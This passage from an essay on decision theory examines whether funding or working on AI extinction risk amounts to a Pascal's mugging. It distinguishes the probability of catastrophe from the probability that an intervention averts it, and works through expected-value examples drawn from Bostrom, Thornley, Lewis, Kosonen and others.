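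If the figures are guesses, the true risk could be far below 10%. It could also be higher, although Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect exaggeration, such as the possibility that people with a high p(doom) are more likely to take up forecasting. But an estimate can be unreliable without being tiny, and a Pascal's mugging involves a tiny probability. In Bostrom's version, Pascal pays even though he is almost certain that the mugger is lying.

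### Three small probabilities

People who call the argument a mugging may be thinking of any of three small probabilities: that an AI catastrophe will happen at all, that a particular act will avert it, or that humanity, if it survives, will go on to have an astronomical number of descendants. A simple formula keeps them apart. If an act lowers the probability of extinction by *p* × *e*, and survivors have a chance *q* of producing *N* future people, the expected number of lives it saves is

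*p* × *e* × (8 billion + *qN*).

Richards and colleagues mainly object that *p* is small. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), who asks for a pint in a pub, exploits the other parts of the formula. Without invoking magic, he appeals to plausible claims about the long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. His argument could work even if extinction were quite likely, because the tiny probability is the chance that buying him a drink would make a difference.

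The best-known tiny number in this debate comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), which covers every danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. He concludes that reducing the risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred million lives, since that reduction is 1 in 100 million, and 10 quadrillion divided by 100 million is 100 million.

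The 1 in 100 million figure is a reduction in risk, *p* × *e*, not the probability of extinction, and nobody can work out the baseline risk from it. Bostrom mentions in the same paper that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10% to 20%. At a baseline risk of 10%, a measure that removes a millionth of a percentage point has an effectiveness of only one ten-millionth. If the baseline risk were itself a millionth of a percentage point, the same reduction would eliminate the danger entirely, but Bostrom's calculation gives the same result in both cases.

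The argument is still open to the charge of mugging because of the other two probabilities. Bostrom also considers a future in which most minds run on computers, with room for 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being correct and calculates that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His figures give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than that.) One might therefore argue, he writes, that even the tiniest reduction in risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. Like the mugger's offer, this reasoning lets a large enough population make up for an act's effect being small, however small it is.

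There is better evidence for the future Bostrom describes than for the mugger's powers, which nobody has any reason to believe in. Astronomers have reasons to think that Earth will stay habitable for a very long time, but that doesn't guarantee that people will still be living on it. The figure of 10 quadrillion lives is based on humanity lasting the full billion years after escaping one catastrophe. If the chance of that were 1%, the hundred million lives would shrink to one million, or a little more if we include shorter futures.

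### The reply that the numbers are ordinary

Defenders of AI safety usually answer the charge by quoting the baseline risk. Ozy Brennan does this in the blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. While working on a magazine article, Brennan asked people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but the work was still worthwhile because of the size of the future.

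Brennan points out that people reason about such probabilities all the time. If a library gives away free ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which day, it makes sense to drop in. Brennan's own guess is only about 1%, but that is roughly the chance that someone has red hair, and far higher than the odds in Bostrom's mugging. Others give much higher estimates. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

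This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that high stakes are enough to make an argument Pascalian. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* also warns against this misuse of the term, since a mugging requires a very small probability too. Brennan agrees with the critics that people shouldn't act on one-in-a-sextillion chances of improving the far future, because people are too bad at estimating them. But Brennan's survey is about *p*, so it can't answer a charge about either of the other probabilities. It also doesn't support the "heavy-handed regulatory oversight" that Brennan recommends, unless the oversight would work.

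Two readers noticed the gap. One, who works in AI safety and sympathizes with the post, offered what they considered the strongest version of the charge, that even if the risk isn't vanishingly small, the amount by which a typical person can change it is. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and one researcher's whole career removes a hundred-millionth of it. The career then has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting catastrophe, which amounts to eight lives saved in expectation if only people now alive count. A good malaria program saves a life for about $4,500, so a $36,000 donation would save as many. A researcher could reply that future generations count too, but then the case for this career would combine a one-in-a-billion chance with a huge number of people who may never exist, which is much closer to what Brennan rejects. If the career removed a millionth of the risk, it would save 800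 people in expectation, and the researcher wouldn't need to count future generations to justify it.

Hiller and Hasan's test doesn't depend on how small the probability is. If the researcher has evidence that the work is more likely to avert a catastrophe than to cause one, the two possibilities don't cancel. Without such evidence, the work is in the same position as the mugger's promise. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of the remote effects in Balfour's argument cancel, but they don't claim all longtermist arguments fail this way.

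The other reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, thought Brennan had picked the wrong probability. The commenter argued that when people accuse longtermists of making a Pascal's wager, the small number they have in mind is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. A high risk of extinction makes that chance even smaller, so quoting a risk of 10% or 50% strengthens the criticism.

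The commenter is right that a vast future is a separate assumption, and that Brennan's figures don't support it. The claim about high risk is weaker. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the chance of a vast future by only a tenth, and a 50% chance halves it. The reduction is dramatic only when extinction is nearly certain. At 99%, the chance of a vast future is a hundred times smaller. The benefit of averting an AI catastrophe also depends on how likely a vast future is once the catastrophe has been averted. A high risk from AI lowers that likelihood only if it is a sign of further dangers, from AI or anything else.

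The argument can also be made without counting future people. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, although he doesn't know how worried to be about extinction. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He counts only people alive today, so the estimate doesn't depend on *qN*. The 0.1% has to be in percentage points, since a relative cut of 0.1% in a 10% risk would save about 800,000 lives. Gowers starts from the risk reduction, which is the quantity that matters, and a chance of one in a thousand is well within the range that people act on in ordinary decisions. But he offers no evidence that mathematicians could achieve this reduction,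 and he reports that the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, expects something like an international treaty to do far more.

### Why a low risk may still be worth reducing

Critics who dismiss precautions because catastrophe is unlikely make the same mistake as people who demand precautions because it is likely. Richards and colleagues use asteroids as an example. They write that an impact could wipe us out, but that the world spends relatively little on preventing one because it is "a relatively low-probability event" and a major effort would take resources from problems such as climate change.

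That may be a good reason not to build a fleet of asteroid deflectors, but it doesn't rule out a modest program to watch for asteroids. Bostrom lists asteroids among the small risks that people can already reduce directly. Suppose a danger has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 8,000 lives. A program that halved the danger would save 4,000 lives in expectation. At the malaria program's price of $4,500 per life, it would be worth up to $18 million, even without counting future people. If the danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone, an $18 million program would need to reduce it by only 0.0005% to save as many lives in expectation.

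Richards and colleagues could use their low estimate of the risk to argue against an AI moratorium, whose drawbacks might outweigh its benefits even if it worked perfectly. The estimate is a much weaker argument against a rule with few drawbacks, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which they think everyone can support. They also want some research on extinction risk to continue, and object only to making it a global priority. But to rank extinction risk against other problems, they would need to compare what the same money and attention could achieve on each, and the probability of extinction is only part of that comparison.

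Narayanan and Kapoor reject the published estimates of the risk, but they also leave out the probability that an intervention would work. They say that a 10% risk over a few decades, if anyone could establish it, would "obviously be high enough" to make AI a top priority for society. Whether governments should then spend heavily would still depend on how much the spending could reduce the risk.

Richards and colleagues make two points about effectiveness that are more useful than the comparison with Pascal. If an AI takeover would require years of visible automation, governments could wait for clearer signs of danger and choose their measures with better information. Waiting would be a serious mistake, though, if the warning came too late or nobody acted on it. They also doubt that trying to predict how a superintelligence might manipulate people would produce any "concrete mitigation strategies".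 If they are right, that research would be a poor use of resources even at Irving's 50%.

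## The view that the chance of averting catastrophe is what counts

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses decision theory to design safer AI systems. In a short April 2026 post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, he argues that quoting a high p(doom) doesn't defend AI safety against the charge of being a Pascal's mugging, because whether something is a mugging depends on the probability of making a difference. He also disagrees with people who make the charge, because he thinks that probability is high enough for AI safety not to be a mugging.

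### The coin and the wallet

Thornley imagines a world where everybody knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time, then send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger answers that it can't be one, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a probability of 50%.

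That answer shouldn't persuade anyone to pay. The coin's 50% chance of landing tails gives you no reason to believe that the stranger can control it. Here *p* is 50% and *e* is one in a bajillion. Paying makes a difference only if the stranger is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so the chance that it does is half of one in a bajillion. With 10 bajillion people at stake, paying still saves five people from hell in expectation, which is why someone who always maximizes expected value might pay. Raising *p* to 100% would only double that number to ten, and it wouldn't make the stranger any more believable.

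One reader said they might hand over the wallet, because a world in which God flips coins is too strange for ordinary judgement. But the same reader came to see that the offer is still a mugging if God's coin is replaced with an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting Earth. Similarly, someone who shares Irving's estimate of a 50% chance of extinction from AI still has no reason to pay a stranger in an alley who promises to prevent it.

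Two hypothetical measures show how misleading *p* can be. Each addresses a danger that would kill all 8 billion people. The first danger has a baseline risk of 50%, and the measure removes one millionth of that risk, a reduction of 0.00005 percentage points, or 4,000 lives saved in expectation. The second danger has a baseline risk of only 0.1%, but the measure removes half of it, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points, or 4 million lives saved in expectation. If the two measures cost the same, a government that chose between them by looking at *p* would pick the first, because its danger is 500 times as likely, and would save a thousandth as many lives in expectation.

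### The missing premise

The argument that Thornley attacks has one premise, that the probability of AI catastrophe is high, and concludes that working on AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging. The coin shows that this doesn't follow. Written out in full, the argument would have to be something like this:

1. The probability of AI catastrophe is high.
2. If the probability of AI catastrophe is high, the chance that you can avert it is high.
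3. So the chance that you can avert it is high.
4. In a Pascal's mugging, the chance of making a difference is tiny.
5. So working on AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging.

People who quote p(doom) usually leave out the doubtful second step. That step resembles a true claim, which is that an act's chance of averting a catastrophe can't be greater than the chance that the catastrophe would happen without the act. So *p* is an upper limit on the probability of making a difference. If *p* were one in a sextillion, no act could have a better chance than that of averting the catastrophe, and the case for any precaution would depend on enormous stakes. Showing that *p* is 10% therefore answers a critic who thinks it is negligible, but the chance of making a difference could still be anywhere from zero to 10%.

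A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, defended the shorter argument. In the commenter's experience, people use it to answer someone who accepts that strong action would reduce the risk, but who has heard so much about the stakes that they suspect the risk is tiny. A high p(doom) is enough to answer that person. The commenter added that these arguments are usually about what society or the US government should do, and that people assume society could greatly reduce the risk.

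Thornley replied that he had mostly met the argument in a different setting, where individuals worried that going to work on AI safety meant falling for a mugging. For them, he wrote, the missing premise is "way too doubtful to leave implicit". He agreed that the premise is uncontroversial enough to leave unstated if the question is whether the world or the US government is falling for a mugging.

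He may have conceded too much. Even the commenter, who believes that society could greatly reduce the risk, didn't think this was certain. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts over several rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts who rated AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend) gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual, and 9% if organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For dangerous AI capabilities, the figure fell from about 22% to 12%. Both changes imply that such efforts would cut the risk by a little under half, which would be more than enough to defeat the charge of mugging.

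The survey is weaker evidence than those figures suggest. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction, and measures that prevent a disaster of that size might do little against a superintelligence. Saeri and colleagues also didn't specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones. And since a useless effort isn't cost-effective, the wording of the question came close to implying that the efforts would work.

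### Whether anyone makes the mistake

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Thornley's target a straw man, saying that everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety did so because the chance of improving the outcome seemed too low. Thornley replied, "That's my point!" If this is the skeptics' objection, a defender who responds with p(doom) doesn't answer it.

Defenders do answer that way. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* is one example, and AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* is a clearer one. The latter rejects the comparison on the grounds that disaster is "quite plausible, and maybe even probable", and doesn't discuss whether anything people do would prevent it. Its footnote concedes that a Pascalian argument might be the only way to justify concern if there were good reason to think catastrophe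 extremely improbable, and advises critics to concentrate on finding such a reason. The coin example counts against that advice, because a critic could accept a 50% risk and still reject the stranger's offer.

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* is a less clear case. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and comments that "probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory". This answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging has the same gap, since it gives the chance of catastrophe and not the chance of averting it. But Bengio is writing about what governments and scientists should do together, and elsewhere in the essay he argues that treaties, regulation and research could reduce the risk. Those arguments supply the missing premise, whether or not they are convincing.

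In one case, the two sides cleared up the confusion. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, describes an alien who needs $20 to repair his ship and promises to come back with "$1 bazillion worth of resources". Cohen compares this with institutes that raise money for AI safety without building any AI, and that in his opinion have accomplished nothing. A reader objected that many surveys put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, so nothing about the case was Pascalian, and asked him to retract. Cohen refused, explaining that he was multiplying three things: the huge benefit of rescue from an AI catastrophe, the "small but not tiny" chance that a catastrophe is coming, and the tiny chance that certain researchers will save us. The reader accepted this reasoning and agreed that virtually nobody thought the safety organizations had a highly effective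 plan.

Thornley wasn't the first to make the point. In 2022, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that "a 1% chance of AI x-risk is not a Pascal's Mugging" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A commenter answered that the relevant probability was the chance that your own efforts would make a difference, which was "vastly lower, possibly bordering on mugging territory". The commenter thought that paying Pascal's mugger was probably rational, and didn't mean to discourage anyone. A third person replied that the chances ran from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million, far from infinitesimal. The commenter thought the lower end might still be small enough to discount. Nobody gave evidence for the range, and they didn't settle the disagreement, but they were now discussing the probability on which the decision depends.

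Another commenter on the forum suggested that people who use the word "Pascalian" are often objecting to changing laws on the basis of subjective beliefs with no track record, rather than claiming that any probability is tiny. On this reading, the similarity to Pascal is that he wanted people to change their lives without evidence about God. Thornley's correction won't satisfy these skeptics, because a guess about the chance of averting catastrophe has no better track record than a guess about p(doom).

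### Whether the chance is high enough

Thornley ends his post by telling readers that their chance of averting doom is high, "or at least high enough". His reasons are that the outcome is still "really up-in-the-air" and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence these leaders through intermediaries. He concludes that their chances are far better than one in a bajillion.

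A reader on LessWrong agreed, and wrote that policymakers are fairly easy to reach, particularly for affluent and educated people who might become donors. The reader added that many policymakers already distrust large technology companies and that AI isn't yet a partisan issue. The reader thought a single conversation with a policymaker or their staff would do far more than almost any other intervention.

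"Bajillion" isn't a number, so a chance could be better than one in a bajillion and still be extremely small. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Thornley what he thought the chance was, and how high it had to be to justify devoting a career to the problem rather than taking an easy precaution like wearing a seatbelt. His post doesn't give a figure for either. One possible standard comes from *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, which argues that chances of one in a million shouldn't raise the Pascalian worry at all, because people routinely act against risks of that size.

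Whether a conversation with a friend of a friend meets that standard depends on much more than the number of introductions. Suppose there are four links between you and a president, and each person has a 10% chance of persuading the next. You have a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the president's mind. If the new policy has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, your overall chance of averting it is one in a million. If each person has only a 1% chance of persuading the next, your overall chance falls to one in ten billion. These figures are guesses, and Thornley's argument provides no way to choose between them. Everyone who wants the president to do the opposite also has a short chain of acquaintances, and an AI company's lobbyists may need only one link.

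His other reason is better. An older post on the forum lists four possibilities: the safety problem may not exist, people may solve it easily in time, it may be a close call, or it may be nearly impossible to solve. Extra work is most likely to change the outcome in a close call, so the more likely a close call is, the greater the chance that one more person makes a difference. We don't know enough to rule out a close call, but that doesn't make one likely.

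The same post contains an example of the kind of answer that the charge of mugging calls for. Its author imagines someone who gives a 10% chance to humanity creating superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance to solving the safety problem with harder and earlier work. This person thinks that five suitable researchers, working for their whole careers, would raise the odds of solving it by 0.3 percentage points. The team would then have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share would be 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. The author invites anyone who finds these numbers too optimistic to say so and explain why. One of them has probably aged badly, since five people would have increased the worldwide effort by 20% when the post appeared and would add a far smaller share now. Still, a critic can see which number to dispute, which isn't possible with "high enough". (A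 full estimate would also subtract the chance that the work causes a catastrophe, as Thornley agreed when a reader raised it.)

### When a measure wouldn't work

People also make the opposite mistake of inferring low risk from low effectiveness. If an AI treaty would be unenforceable, for example, that is a reason to doubt the treaty, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. It may even be a reason to raise a p(doom), because forecasters usually allow for the precautions they expect. In the earlier example of a law with an even chance of passing, a forecaster who learned that the law was useless should raise p(doom) from 7.5% to 10%.

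*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) describes a similar effect in the climate debate. Participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures and then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, only 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market (Duke Today, 2014). The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed. The parallel is only partial, because those Republicans presumably disliked regulation, which isn't the same as thinking it wouldn't work. But the experiment shows that people's opinion of a remedy can change how serious they think the problem is, and someone who opposes AI regulation may be tempted to lower their p(doom) for the same reason.

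It is possible to keep the two probabilities separate. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues against pausing AI while accepting that AI poses a "moderate existential risk". Wolajacy argues that a pause would scare off investors and might leave humanity without superintelligence for good, which wolajacy considers a worse fate than the risk. Even someone who rejects every part of this argument can recognize that it is about the harm a pause would do.

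Others accept the danger but conclude that nothing is worth doing because the proposed measures won't work. Bengio replies to people who say the genie is out of the bottle that a measure doesn't have to eliminate the risk to be worth taking. He wants to layer many imperfect measures so that each covers some of the others' failures. Three measures that each remove 20% of whatever risk is left would together remove almost half of the original risk, though they would remove less if the same event could defeat all three. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* objects to a more specific fatalistic assumption, that artificial general intelligence is coming whatever anyone does. If enough people in government share that assumption, nobody will try to stop AGI, and the assumption will seem to have been right.

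A poor record isn't enough to justify giving up either. When someone argued that governments had made a mess of pandemic and climate policy, a commenter on LessWrong replied that even a 10% chance of a policy reducing the risk seemed worth taking. Whether it is worth taking depends on the stakes and the price. In the earlier example with a loss of $1 trillion, a $1 billion policy with a 10% chance of halving the risk has an expected effectiveness of 5%. The policy is worth $10 billion if the baseline risk is 20%, but only $500 million if it is 1%, in which case the government should not adopt it because it costs more than it is worth.

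If one measure fails this test, another may pass. Cohen's reader conceded that safety researchers might have little chance of saving us, but argued for a coordinated pause in AI development instead, calling it a bet with odds of 5% or better. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* similarly argues that development should stop because current efforts to make AI safe won't be enough. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because showing that research won't work doesn't show that a pause will. The reader's 5% estimate needs as much support as any claim about research.

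The alternatives also affect each other. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate how dangerous a new system would be, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. A test that reliably detects dangerous systems won't reduce the risk if nobody can stop a company from building them. A government that can stop companies may do so at the wrong time if it has no such test. Someone who judges each measure separately could find neither effective and reject both, although they would work well together.

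The alternative doesn't have to involve AI. The post *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* starts from a 6% chance that AI destroys the world. It supposes that some interventions would remove a tenth of this risk, and that we have a 10% chance of identifying them and then a 10% chance of carrying them out. Multiplying these figures by 8 billion lives gives 480,000 lives saved in expectation. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saves a life for $4,000, so by comparison the effort would be worth up to $1.92 billion. But the author thinks both 10% chances are much too optimistic. If each were 1%, the expected saving would fall to 4,800 lives and the effort would be worth only $19.2 million.

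The author does not dispute the 6% but therefore gives to the malaria charity, while still thinking the world should spend more on AI safety than it does. One commenter thought the post was too pessimistic about carrying out a solution, because doing so might not require every major government and technology company to agree. The commenter also argued that restraint has held before, citing large-scale editing of human embryos, which many could have attempted but, as far as the commenter knew, nobody had.

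We can use the same figures to decide when research into what would work is worth funding. If a research program could double the chance of identifying a good intervention from 10% to 20%, it would save another 480,000 lives in expectation and be worth a further $1.92 billion, even though we would probably still fail to find one. This assumes a 10% chance that governments and companies would carry out whatever the researchers found, and the research would save nobody if that chance were zero.

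## Whether one person's effort or a whole society's is being judged

Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. A government deciding whether to fund all of them is considering a 1 in 100 chance of averting extinction, which would save 80 million lives in expectation. Each person's average share of that chance is one in a million. Someone who joins in order to save the world will almost certainly not be the reason it survives, and may start to feel like the victim of a Pascal's mugging, who gives up something of value for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

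The expected value per career is the same from both points of view. One millionth of 8 billion is 8,000 lives, and 10,000 careers at 8,000 lives each come to 80 million. The cost divides in the same way, so if the whole program passes the test *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, the average career passes it too. At the malaria program's price of $4,500 per life, 8,000 lives are worth $36 million, which is more than most careers cost. (The average share can differ from the marginal share, which is how much the risk would rise if one particular person quit, and which may be close to zero if colleagues would take over the work.)

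Whether we judge the government's effort or the researcher's therefore matters only if small probabilities deserve special treatment. Many people think they do, because ignoring very small probabilities is the most natural way to refuse Pascal's mugger. But anyone who ignores them has to say how small is too small, and whether that limit applies to the government's 1 in 100 or the researcher's 1 in a million.

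### One in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, had heard people say that they put some risk at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, he says he thinks this is a mistake. A chance that is a hundred times smaller makes the work a hundred times less valuable, other things equal, but people still have to calculate whether the work is worthwhile. He proposes one in a million as a cautious limit for calling a probability Pascalian, and supports it with examples of ordinary prudence.

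His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the risk of an engine failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines nevertheless fly planes that can land safely with one engine out, train pilots in simulators to handle the failure, and have them plan their response before each takeoff. A pilot who skipped a refresher course would probably come to no harm, but nobody thinks the pilots who attend have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

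The chance of casting the deciding vote in an election is even smaller. Lewis cites estimates of between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, so the chance is below one in a million in any election with more than 10 million voters. Some effective altruists defend voting as a form of charity, arguing that a better government benefits the whole population enough to make up for the small chance. Anyone who ignores one-in-a-million chances has to give up this defense. Lewis also puts the risk of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that somebody is watching for one.

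The engine and asteroid figures are baseline risks, while the voting figure is the probability of making a difference. Mixing them doesn't weaken Lewis's argument, because the chance that a particular simulator session or telescope makes the difference must be even smaller than the baseline risk. Lewis accepts that some of these precautions may not be worth their cost, and that perhaps airlines should save money by being a little less careful. But that would be because the expected benefits are too low, which is an ordinary objection unrelated to Pascal.

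In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) made a related argument under the name "sheltering in the herd". A principle strict enough to rule out most longtermist work will usually also rule out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors, so critics who want to keep those can't easily use it against AI safety. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts a version by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million chance of death, and that it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. These comparisons support a project only if its chance of success is in that range, as it is for the average career in the invented example but not for a career with a one in a trillion chance.

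### The whole route

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he rejected every argument for reducing existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a large payoff. A reader asked whether this ruled out giving $100 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. The reader supposed that MIRI had a reasonable chance of reducing the risk, but that $100 would raise that chance by only a tiny amount.

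The reader gave the $100 after Yudkowsky replied that any large effort that either succeeds or fails will unavoidably have a small chance of success per extra unit of effort. He said it would be Pascal's wager only if the "whole route-to-humanity-being-OK" had a tiny probability, and someone then used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the next unit of effort should go to a different risk.

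This test concerns the chance that the whole effort works. So a high baseline risk isn't enough to pass it, and the stranger in Thornley's story would fail it.

In another thread, Yudkowsky discussed a calculation based on a speaker's estimates: an 80% chance that someone would eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone if it had no safeguards, a 40% chance that people would develop safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason they succeeded. Multiplied together, these give a chance of between 7% and 8% that current work saves humanity. The first two give a 64% chance of catastrophe if nobody develops safeguards, and the last two give a 12% chance that current work supplies them. If that 12% were one in a billion, the danger would be no smaller, but the effort would fail Yudkowsky's test.

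Yudkowsky disputed some of the estimates but thought a 7% chance of a large payoff was an ordinary reason to act, comparable to the odds of an internet startup. He said he wouldn't join a long-term project whose chance of saving the world was only 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times stricter than Lewis's limit, but it applies to whole projects, while Lewis's applies to anything a person might do. The hypothetical program of 10,000 careers meets both limits.

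Another participant objected to the 30%, arguing that a donor who relies on the 7% would have to be 30% confident of having picked the one organization whose funding decides whether everybody lives or dies, and that no donor could be that confident. This is a good objection to applying a whole field's figure to one group within it. Yudkowsky's reply explains why the effect of $100 is bound to be small, but it doesn't help the donor work out how much of the field's 7% to credit to MIRI.

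### Actions that add up

A commenter on LessWrong thought Thornley should have put more emphasis on how small contributions add up. In the commenter's version of the coin story, you can take a bajillion separate actions, each with a one in a bajillion effect, which together make it certain that 10 bajillion people go to heaven. What you give up in total is far smaller than the gain. If you refuse each action because its own chance is too small, everyone goes to hell. The commenter called a worry about mugging that leads to this result "just dumb", and argued that 10,000 altruists who could together reduce p(doom) substantially should want to do so. The commenter added, however, that humanity's decision to assign one more person to the problem isn't quite the same as that person's own decision.

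However, small chances don't always add up. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines a googolplex of people who each meet Pascal's mugger. Either the mugger has magic powers or he doesn't, so even if they all pay, the chance that anybody receives the reward is still tiny, just as buying many copies of the same lottery ticket doesn't improve the odds of winning. AI safety researchers who try unrelated methods can raise the overall chance that one succeeds. But if all their methods depend on the same false assumption about how advanced AI will work, they will all fail, and hiring more people to work on those methods won't help.

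For contributions that do add up, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested judging a grant's odds by what all the grants humanity can afford could achieve together. If the world spent $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, it could make 10 million grants of $7,000. The commenter would be happy with a 1 in 10 million chance per grant, and even with 1 in a billion, which adds up to about 1% across all the grants. At 1 in a trillion per grant, the total would be only 1 in 100,000, and the commenter would be much more skeptical.

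### Rules for ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers want a formal rule for ignoring very small probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat them as zero, however much is at stake. According to Kosonen, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea in the eighteenth century to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected prize. Nicholas Smith defends a weaker version, which permits us to ignore such probabilities but doesn't require it.

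Supporters disagree widely about the threshold. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, since reasonable people don't worry about that. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, although he thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

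They also have to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, you assume that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will happen, then maximize expected value as usual. If the baseline risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, it stays above most thresholds with or without your donation, so the donation's small effect on the risk still counts. Naive discounting wouldn't even protect you from Thornley's stranger, because heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50% whether or not you pay him.

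To refuse the stranger, you need what Kosonen calls state discounting. It divides the possibilities into those where catastrophe happens whatever you do, those where it happens unless you act, and those where it doesn't happen either way. If the chance that your act prevents catastrophe is below the threshold, you ignore that possibility, and the act then seems to achieve nothing.

Kosonen applies this to a donor with $10,000. She borrows deliberately cautious figures from Greaves and MacAskill, who assume a 1 in 1,000 risk of an AI catastrophe over the next century and a $1 billion program that would remove 1% of that risk, lowering it by 1 in 100,000. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, the $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. On the same assumption, the amount someone must spend before state discounting gives it any weight varies greatly across the three thresholds.

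| Threshold | Smallest amount that counts |
|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | about $690 million |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents |

By Buffon's standard even the $1 billion program is pointless, while by Monton's standard almost any gift is large enough. But the donor may not need a threshold to decide if only people alive today count. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 0.8 lives in expectation, and Kosonen assumes that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives, so the malaria charity has the higher expected value.

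### Cutting a plan into steps

Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities can lead people to reject a worthwhile plan if they divide it into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Lewis estimates, very roughly, that crossing a British road without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would ignore this risk every time, and at one crossing a day for 80 years, they would have about a one in five chance of being badly hurt. Similarly, if a 40-year career in the invented example has a one in a million chance of averting extinction, each of its roughly 10,000 working days has a chance of about 1 in 10 billion, and a researcher who considered each day separately might decide that none was worth working.

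People can also divide an effect among those it affects. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone at a crowded celebration fires a gun into the air. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point about malaria, noting that a $3,000 donation has a good chance of saving a life but only a minute chance of saving any particular child.

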